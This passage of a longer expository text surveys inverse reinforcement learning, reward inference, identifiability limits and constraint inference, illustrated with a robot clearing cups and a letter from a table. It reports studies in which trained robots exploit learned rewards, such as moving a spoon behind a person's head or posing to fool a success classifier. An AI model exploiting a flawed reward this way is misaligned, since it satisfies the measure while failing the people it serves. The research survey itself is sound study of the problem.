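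Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that works despite the ambiguity. Their example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and other factors. They said they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Copying an expert's exact path wouldn't work either, because the traffic is different every time.

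They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The programmer chooses the features φ, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and the weights w are unknown. A policy's total reward then depends only on its feature expectations,

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)],

which are the average amounts of each feature that the policy produces, with later steps counting a little less because γ is below 1. The total reward is w·μ(π). If the robot's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its total reward is also within ε, whatever the true weights are, as long as the vector w has a length of at most 1.

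The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores it by the widest margin. It trains a new policy to maximize its score under those weights, then looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats both policies, and continues until the margin drops below ε. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The robot can then perform about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, even though that function is still unknown.

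The guarantee covers only what the features measure. If they measure cups in the sink, cups broken and seconds spent, a robot can match the owner on all three and still soak the letter. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. This bound is small when the omission is minor, but large when the letter is important and no feature tracks paper.

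### Maximum entropy, with one update by hand

Methods based on margins treat the demonstration as a clear winner, and real demonstrations are often inconsistent or clumsy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every possible path ζ a probability:

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

In this formula, f_ζ contains the feature totals along the path, θ contains the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths would match the demonstrator's average feature totals. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

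The formula looks like the Boltzmann formula in inverse planning, but it applies to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A formula applied to single actions gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, only because the other two split later. Ziebart and colleagues' formula gives each route a third.

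Learning consists of adjusting the weights to make the demonstrated paths more probable. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ)·f_ζ,

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the person produces more of some feature than the current weights predict, its weight goes up.

The example below shows one update for three ways of clearing the table. The two features are minutes spent and things ruined. The owner always carries everything carefully.

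| Way of clearing the table | Minutes | Things ruined | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 0.08 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Dump the cups and the letter in the sink | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Carry the cups to the sink and the letter to the desk | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Both weights start at 0, so all three ways are equally likely, and the expected features are 0.53 minutes and 1.33 things ruined. The demonstration takes 1 minute and ruins 0 things. The gradient is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 for minutes and 0 − 1.33 = −1.33 for things ruined, and with a step size of 1 these become the new weights. Careful carrying now scores 0.47, dumping −1.10 and sweeping −3.96. The exponentials of these scores are 1.60, 0.33 and 0.02, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

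The weight on ruined things makes sense, but the weight on minutes is positive, as if the owner enjoyed taking longer. The only careful option on the list is also the slowest, so a preference for care looks the same in the data as a preference for slowness. Suppose the programmer adds a fourth option, careful carrying with a rest in the middle, which takes two minutes. The owner never does that, and the weight on minutes turns negative at the second update. As in inverse planning, the result depends on which alternatives the programmer includes.

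Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes with 22 features, such as road types and turns, and tested the learned weights on 7,403 trips not used to learn them. The route the method rated most likely between the start and destination matched at least 90% of the real route's distance on 53% of trips. The figure was 51% for the best competing IRL method and 43% for predicting the fastest route.

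The gain over other IRL methods is small. The gap to the fastest route is more interesting because it suggests the drivers cared about more than time. The destination was given, so the weights captured how drivers like to reach a goal, which is part of what a robot would need to know about clearing tables. But predicting routes is an easier test of the learned reward than having a machine optimize it.

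### Replacing the features with networks

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) represented the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Computation remained a problem because many IRL algorithms have to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjust the reward.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the demonstrator does. Their method, GAIL, aims for that match directly, without running IRL first. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the robot's. The robot receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, and the two train in alternation. Because the robot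 practices in the environment, it also gets into states that a cloned policy is never trained on, such as holding a tilted cup. The discriminator can distinguish these states from the demonstrator's, so the robot earns more reward by avoiding them.

GAIL produces a good imitator but no usable reward. When the robot matches the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator's output is 0.5 for everything, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

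D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s).

The network g represents the reward, and the network h accounts for the credit given for getting closer to something rewarding. Without this separation, a learned reward might give points for walking left with a cup because the sink was on the left during the demonstrations, and those points would mislead the robot once the layout changed. Restricting g to the current state makes it represent which states are worth reaching. Fu and colleagues prove that a fully trained g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if actions have predictable results and the true reward also depends only on the state.

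In their experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same after training and far better when it changed. But adversarial training has a reputation for instability, so *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn, which learns a single network of action values and derives both the policy and the reward from it.

### Rewards that fit the data and fail in use

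A network that learns its own features can learn the wrong ones, and the training data may not reveal the mistake. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used preferences instead of plain demonstrations, so the learner sees two trajectories, A and B, and a label for the better one. The probability that B beats A is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), which is Ziebart and colleagues' formula with only two paths.

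The researchers wrote a true reward function for each task and trained an expert on it. They added varying amounts of noise to the expert's actions to get better and worse trajectories, and labeled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward. They trained a network to learn a reward from these labels, and trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

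| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the good ones, so the failures weren't due to poor training. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the failing policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

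In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller distance in front of the face correlated with a better result. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because speed was slightly correlated with success in the data. Both are cases of literal fulfillment, although the faulty rewards were learned rather than written by hand.

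In a variation that resembles the problem of the soaked letter, the researchers removed information about the food from the observations. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot didn't need to see the food to feed someone. But the reward network depended on this information, and without it the success rate of a policy trained on the learned reward fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

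Higher accuracy on the training distribution did not reliably improve behavior. With noisy labels, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. A penalty for straying from the training data made behavior worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. In the scratching task, performance improved greatly once the researchers supplied a ready-made feature indicating whether a scratch had happened, but this again relies on a programmer to choose the features.

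These rewards came from comparisons, so the results don't automatically apply to IRL. Demonstrations alone seem unlikely to be safer, though, because successful ones show even less of what failure looks like. For example, they wouldn't show a spoon behind someone's head. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards to an expert's recorded steps in simple grid worlds. In one altered world, a distorted reward still happened to produce a good policy, but in another, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

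Adversarial methods partly solve this problem because they keep training on whatever the robot does next. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker and received its reward from a classifier trained to recognize success. The robot found an odd arm position for which the classifier's estimate of success was 1.0, even though the task was not done. A method called VICE addresses this by adding such cases to the training data as examples of failure. The same approach should discourage putting the spoon behind the head, since no demonstrator did so.

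This corrects the mistakes that one policy makes while training, which may not be enough to train the next one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated this kind of test on rewards corrected with human feedback. The corrected rewards could generally train a new policy, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the one used during the repair. A household robot that optimized a learned reward for years would put it under far more optimization pressure than this test did.

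### Learning the link from examples

All the IRL methods so far rely on a behavioral model, usually the assumption that people do roughly what is best for their goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI; Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from data how behavior relates to reward. It trains two networks on many tasks for which both the behavior and the reward are known. The first condenses several trajectories into a code for the task, and the second uses that code to predict the reward at any state. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true rewards. Given behavior from a new task, SRI can then predict the reward without assuming that the behavior was sensible.

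This lets the method learn from gestures. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the demonstrator only reached toward the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. One trained on the true reward scored 0.90, while behavioral cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less. A robot with this ability might understand a hand moving sideways over a table as a request to clear the table rather than a movement to copy.

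SRI also worked well when demonstrators were consistently wrong. When the arm circled a spot away from the real goal, SRI scored 0.93 on reaching tasks, compared with 0.96 with the true reward. On an older grid-world benchmark, which gives the learner the demonstrator's complete policy, SRI recovered nearly all the available reward from every type of flawed demonstrator and matched or beat the best earlier method in every condition. These results are among the strongest of the past two years for learning rewards from behavior without text.

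Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, SRI's policies approach the best performance that the observed behavior allows. One condition is that new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training behavior, so the guarantee does not cover people who nod if the network learned from people who point.

The labels came from reward functions that programmers had written for the simulator. The main experiments used 12.8 million labels, 10,000 for each of 1,280 tasks. With the misleading circling demonstrations and only 80 tasks of 100 labels each, the score fell to 0.50 on reaching and 0.02 on pick-and-place. When the labels missed regions that a policy might explore, SRI sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit, much as in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

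The labeled states don't have to appear in the demonstrations, which helps with the table because a simulator can include soaked letters and broken cups even though the owner never sweeps. But somebody has to mark the soaked letter as bad, so the robot learns that letters matter from the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that future systems might estimate rewards from other signals, including facial expressions. An owner's look of dismay at a wet letter would provide a label without language, but only after the letter was wet.

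## Why many different goals fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning returns one reward function, but many others usually fit the demonstrations just as well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Some of the alternatives are harmless, but others would make a robot do the opposite of what the person wanted. Which ones remain depends on what the observer can assume about how people act on what they want. Even an observer whose behavioral model is exactly right cannot identify a single reward function.

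### Two rewards for carrying a cup

Suppose someone takes a cup from the table to the sink in three steps. One reward function gives 100 points for the last step and nothing for the first two. Another gives 25, 22 and 20 points for the three steps. The second can be made from the first by potential-based reward shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in this example, so a reward counts 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

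| Step | First reward | Φ before | Φ after | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Walk to the sink | 0 | 50 | 80 | 22 | 22 |
| Put the cup in | 100 | 80 | 0 | −80 | 20 |

Over the whole path, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate Φ terms cancel and Φ is zero at the end, so only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is −20. The first reward function gives a total of 0.81 × 100 = 81, and the second gives 25 + 19.8 + 16.2 = 61. Someone who could toss the cup into the sink in a single step would get 100 under the first and 80 under the second, which is also 20 less. Every path from the same starting point shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of paths doesn't change.

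The first reward function describes someone who wants the cup in the sink, and the second describes someone who likes holding cups and standing near sinks, but no record of the person's movements can show which is correct. Programmers sometimes take advantage of this by adding shaping, because points for progress help a robot learn faster. The term that AIRL's network h absorbs has the same form.

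### What different agents reveal

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains undetermined about an agent's reward under the three most common behavioral models. An optimal agent takes only the best actions, while a Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes makes mistakes. A maximum-entropy agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, so it tends to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin. It might take a slow direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections it could miss.

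The behavior of Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents does not reveal how their reward function has been shaped, or how it divides the reward for an action among the possible outcomes. Suppose a cup placed on a crowded draining board stays upright half the time and tips over half the time. A reward function that gives 10 points for an upright cup and 0 for a tipped one averages 5 points, and so does one that gives 0 for an upright cup and 10 for a tipped one. The person behaves the same way under both, because only the average affects the choice.

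In the same environment, neither ambiguity matters, because with unlimited data the learned reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. How often an agent makes a mistake shows how bad it considers that mistake, so an optimal agent, which makes none, reveals less. If the owner always carries the cups carefully, a learner that assumes optimality can't tell whether the owner would rather leave them on the table or smash them. This matters when a robot is too clumsy to carry the cups carefully and has to choose between the other two options.

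The table shows when two reward functions that fit the same behavior would lead a robot to act differently.

| Difference between the two reward functions | Same environment | Actions have different effects | Different discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can reverse the ranking of policies |
| Reward moved between outcomes of one action | Harmless | Can reverse the ranking | Harmless |
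| Any change that keeps the same actions best | Ranking of the other actions is unreliable | Can reverse the ranking | Can reverse the ranking |

### When the kitchen changes

The draining board example shows how an ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. In a new kitchen with a roomy board, a cup stays upright whenever the robot puts it down carefully. One reward function favors putting the cup down carefully there, and the other favors knocking it over. In Skalse and Abate's own example, an agent on a slippery floor may slide diagonally when it tries to step right. Two reward functions both favor stepping right on that floor, but on a dry floor one of them favors stepping left.

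Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If actions have even slightly different effects in a new environment, some pairs of reward functions fit the old behavior equally well but have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment.

A different discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose the owner can walk straight from the table to the armchair or stop at the sink on the way. Suppose we also add 900 points for the step to the sink and subtract 1,000 for the step after it. If the owner's γ is 0.9, the two changes add up to 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they don't affect the owner's behavior. If the robot's programmer sets γ to 0.89, they add up to +10, and the robot will stop at the sink even when going straight to the armchair is better by 9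 points. Larger numbers would produce a larger error. Programmers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and nobody knows the owner's γ.

These proofs show that bad reward functions exist, but not that a learner would choose one. Few learners would infer a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000 from a walk across a kitchen. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates can remove the ambiguity. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, it can't be shifted between outcomes, and if a reward function can reward only a single transition, shaping is impossible. But these restrictions help only if the person's true reward function satisfies them. A goal like "bare table, cups whole, letter dry" probably can't be expressed as a reward for a single transition.

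### Watching people in several places

If two reward functions predict the same behavior in one kitchen but different behavior in another, an observer can also tell them apart by watching the person in both. For example, someone who places cups carefully even when the draining board is roomy doesn't want them to tip over.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing a maximum-entropy agent in two environments is typically enough to identify its reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behavior. The environments must differ in the effects of actions or in the discount factor, so that no other shaping term leaves behavior unchanged in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and to two experts in the same environment with different discount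 factors, who could be a patient and an impatient person in the same household.

A learner that can choose the environments does even better. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that identifies a reward function over d states to within ε. The number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), so at ε = 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 raises that number by about half.

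A robot that learns from footage can't rearrange the kitchens it sees, but footage from thousands of homes provides plenty of variety. However, these methods assume that the reward function is the same everywhere. Two families may treat letters differently because their kitchens differ or because they care about different things, and one person may be rougher with a café's cups than with their own. Even so, variety looks like a good way to address the ambiguities described so far, provided that the behavioral model is right.

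### When nobody knows how wants become actions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that condition. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into actions, including every bias and lapse, and the resulting policy is p(R). An observer can see the policy but not p or R.

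Even an observer with perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, the most that watching could ever provide, can't rule out any reward function. Further observation wouldn't help, because the observer can already predict every action. For any reward function R, some planner turns R into the observed policy. For example, a planner could ignore R and always produce that policy.

Here are four explanations of an owner who always carries the cups carefully to the sink.

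| Planner | Reward function | What a robot would do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | R: points for whole cups in the sink | Carry the cups carefully |
| Picks the worst action | −R: the same points with a minus sign | Smash the cups |
| Follows a fixed habit | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Picks the action with the most immediate points | One point for whatever the owner does in each state | Copy the owner |

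Observing someone in more kitchens can't show whether they maximize a reward function R or minimize −R, because both produce identical behavior in every kitchen. A robot's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behavior.

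A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, though most people would find it absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any explanation, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The habit explanation is the policy plus a few symbols, which makes it about as short as an explanation can be. Turning R and its planner into −R and the reversed planner takes little more than two minus signs, so a learner can't use simplicity to distinguish an owner who wants the cups safe from one who wants them smashed.

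(Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. But whoever designed it would need to know the right explanation already.)

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the last step of the argument, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the habit. Their main reason is that a reasonable explanation has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which the policy doesn't contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each offer was due to bias. People also disagree about such judgments. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different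 ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

It seems plausible that the shortest program for a person's policy contains something like goals, because goals summarize behavior compactly, and a learner might find them by examining the program's parts. The learner would still have to decide which parts are wants and which are biases, and the problem with the minus sign remains whether or not the program contains goals.

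The first premise of the hopeful argument, that behavior carries enough information about purposes, is therefore false if it refers to behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. Their result doesn't rule out a weaker premise, that behavior carries enough information for an observer who already knows something about how people plan. How well that version holds up depends on how accurate the observer's assumptions have to be.

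### How wrong an assumption can be

Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality can safely have the wrong β, because this only rescales the learned reward. If the learned reward has to rank every policy correctly, no other error is safe. If it only has to identify the best policy, the learner can handle any demonstrator who tries every action occasionally and takes the best ones most often. This result probably covers many everyday tasks. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't safely be wrong about the demonstrator at all.

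Other errors are much worse. A slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what actions do, can put the learned reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. Small deviations from the assumed policy can even reverse the learned ranking. But the proof of that last result relies on people who barely care how things turn out, so a robot that misjudged them would do them little harm.

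Psychological biases lie between these extremes because they are neither tiny nor random. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied these biases in simulated people, because a real person's true reward function isn't available to compare with the inferred one. They built eight kinds of imperfect planner, including short-sighted ones, optimistic ones and ones that overestimate their control over events. A program was given the planners' behavior in small random environments and used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

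When the program treated biased planners as Boltzmann-rational, its estimate of their goals could become less accurate than before it observed them. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent took a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond its planning range. A program that assumed Boltzmann-rationality would infer that the agent valued the two rewards about equally.

With the correct model, however, some biases made people's goals easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if its reward function gave speed enough weight, and the typical probability rose to 0.50.

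Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength often worked better than the Boltzmann assumption. This suggests that a rough knowledge of human psychology might be enough for a robot. But Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a single bias, while a real person has many, some of which nobody has described yet.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might wrongly infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again. A household robot could make the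 same mistake with a half-written letter.

Their method trains a neural network to act as the planner and then searches for the reward function that would make this network reproduce the observed behavior. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the method needs assumptions. It assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the true reward function is available for some of the tasks. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was so much less accurate than an exact planner that the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

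Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) later succeeded with demonstrators who were consistently wrong, which suggests that the practical obstacle is smaller than it looked in 2019. But SRI also needs tasks with known rewards.

An observer can also be wrong about what a person could have done instead. Suppose the owner washes the cups by hand because the dishwasher is broken. A robot that thinks the dishwasher works will infer that the owner dislikes it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some errors of this kind are very harmful, while others do no harm on average. It suggests that when a choice makes little sense given the options a robot has assumed, the robot might check those options with the person. A robot without language could open the dishwasher and see how the owner reacts. A system that learns from recorded video can't do that, and the video may not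 show the dishwasher at all.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People constantly infer what others want and often reach the same answer, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They most likely come from evolution, although experiments with infants would have to determine how much of this knowledge is innate.

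Programmers can also build in assumptions, and a few modest ones help a lot. If people generally do better than chance at getting what they want, the owner isn't trying to smash the cups and failing every time. If what people do depends on what they want, the habit explanation is wrong too. But these assumptions aren't enough to tell whether someone who hasn't touched a letter for a week is procrastinating or has lost interest. An observer would also need to know a lot about letters and people.

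Stuart Russell questioned whether the impossibility result mattered in practice, using a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but answered that a parent playing against a young child may well try to lose and sometimes fail. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from the moves alone, and needs background knowledge to understand the context that distinguishes them. Such knowledge isn't always visible. For example, the look of a dollar bill doesn't show that it is worth more than Monopoly money. Text is one place to find this knowledge.

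Armstrong then gave both situations to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one prompt, Kasparov made a weak queen move in a match for a $700,000 prize, and the model's answer was that he wanted to win. In the other, he made the same move against a young daughter he was encouraging to play, and the model's answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned people's normative assumptions from text and can use them to infer goals. One caveat was that a model's words have to refer to the right things in the world. The conclusion has held up well, as later models are much better at interpreting what people mean.

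A system without text needs a substitute for it. Programmers could supply labeled examples, as they did for SRI, but the system would then rely largely on their judgment.

Footage of people together looks more promising to me than hand-written rules or simulated labels, because people respond to one another's goals. For example, when a cup tips over beside a half-written letter, someone snatches the letter away, and its owner looks relieved. The rescuer has judged what the owner wanted, and viewers can see that judgment without hearing a word. Recordings of people helping, correcting and apologizing to one another might therefore provide some of the information about human goals that a language model gets from text.

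But these recordings are still records of behavior, so the impossibility result applies to them too. The system would have to assume from the start that people who rush in are usually trying to help and are usually right about what the other person wants. Otherwise, the footage would fit equally well with a rescuer who was trying to ruin the letter and an owner who was disappointed that it was dry.

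## Inferring the limits people respect but never state

Fulfilling a goal literally usually breaks a side constraint. The third premise of the hopeful argument is that a learner can infer these constraints by watching people. Respecting a constraint doesn't always show in behavior, but it often takes extra time or effort, and an observer who knows there was a quicker or easier option can treat that extra time or effort as evidence of the constraint.

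### A detour around a rug

Suppose a person walks from a door to a table. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses a rug, and the route around the rug takes 9. An observer starts with a prior of 0.01 that the rug is off limits. As in the kitchen example, each step reduces the reward by 1 and β is 1.

If the rug is ordinary floor, the person can take either route, and the probability of taking the longer one is e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹) = 0.018. If the rug is off limits, the person can take only the longer route, so its probability is 1. A detour is therefore about 56 times as likely if the rug is off limits. Seeing one detour raises the probability that the rug is off limits from 0.01 to 0.36, and seeing a second raises it to 0.97.

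The strength of the evidence depends on how tempting the shortcut is:

| Where the rug lies | After one walk that avoids it | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing it saves 4 steps | 0.36 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |
| Crossing it saves 1 step | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| In a corner, on no route to the table | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom row would stay the same after a thousand walks, because those walks are equally likely whether the person treasures the rug in the corner or never thinks about it.

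The calculation also assumes we know how much the person wants to avoid each extra step. Someone who enjoys the view from a window on the longer route would walk the same 9 steps as someone obeying a limit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore generally assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of limits that explains the behavior the reward doesn't.

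### Choosing among many possible limits

A real room has thousands of possible limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a way to rank them. The program starts with a reward function and a model of the room without limits. It uses Ziebart and colleagues' formula, in which a path's probability is its exponential score divided by Z, the total score of all possible paths. Adding a limit removes paths from Z but doesn't change the scores of the paths people took, so those paths become more probable. The best limit excludes the most probability without excluding any path people took.

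If the program could forbid any combination of states, actions and features, it would always forbid everything that nobody did. It therefore uses only simple limits, each on a single state, action or feature. It adds them one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit too little.

The table with the cups and the letter shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose each second carries a penalty of 1 and β is 0.1. With no limits, the program predicts that people will sweep 92% of the time, dump everything in the sink 8%, and carry things carefully 0.4%. The owner always carries things carefully. A ban on broken cups would exclude the 92%, but a ban on wet paper would exclude 99.6%, because sweeping and dumping both soak the letter, so the program adds the ban on wet paper first. That leaves only careful carrying, so a ban on broken cups would improve nothing and the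 program never adds it. On an evening with cups but no letter, a robot with this one limit would sweep. Recordings of the owner clearing the cups on such an evening would correct the mistake, which is another reason to want varied footage.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program first learned a reward from walks through the empty space, then had to locate the obstacle from the walks around it alone. It found the middle of the obstacle and enough of the rest to make crossing it unlikely, but it also marked three places where there was nothing to avoid. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would rarely have moved that way even without the ban.

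The method also needs every demonstration to respect the limit. If the person with the rug crosses it once to catch a falling child, the method rules out that the rug is off limits. A softer rule allows for occasional crossings. Suppose people who keep off a rug still cross it on 5% of their walks. After two detours and one crossing, the probability that the person is keeping off it is 0.59 instead of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers methods for both hard constraints, which allow no violations, and soft constraints, which only keep the expected amount of violation below a threshold.

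### From grids to robots

Later methods are called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The program computes the best policy under the limits it has found so far, then adds a limit wherever that policy goes but the demonstrator never does. It repeats this until its policy matches the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on Scobee and Sastry's formula but represented the limits with a neural network, which can handle continuous positions and speeds. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

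Researchers usually test these methods on simulated robots with a hidden rule, such as a speed limit. One benchmark uses recordings of real traffic on German highways, and the program has to find the limits on speed and on the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues point out that a safe distance depends on the weather, the speed and the traffic, so it isn't a single number.

To find out what is off limits, many of these methods have to try things out or learn from recordings of behavior that may break the rules, and collecting that data can mean smashing cups. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) removed this requirement in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program first learns from safe demonstrations how actions change the state. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the actions at random, and predicts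 where each variation would have led. If a variation would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's actions, counting the reward still to come, the program treats it as evidence of a limit. This is the reasoning from the rug example, except that the program generates the shortcuts itself.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the program infers the limits correctly when its predictions are exact and the demonstrator is perfect, because a perfect demonstrator would have taken any better option that broke no rule. In four simulated mazes, the regions the program marked as unsafe overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 means a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had data from policies that might break the rules. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new method's limits broke the hidden rule 35% to 97% less often than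 policies trained with the earlier method's limits. This is progress for household robots, which could have plenty of recordings of careful people and very few of accidents.

The main method still assumes a known reward. It also can't distinguish an owner who refuses a shortcut from one who has never thought of it. It would infer that sweeping the cups to the floor is off limits, which happens to be right. But if nobody in the footage has thought of using a tray, the robot might also avoid using one.

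Watching people with different goals should help reveal the limits they share, because different shortcuts would tempt them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated walkers on a small grid, half of whom liked grass and half of whom liked rocks. Neither group entered the water, and from 20 unlabeled paths the program inferred both preferences and identified the water as off limits. But it also marked as off limits some ordinary tiles that weren't on anyone's way.

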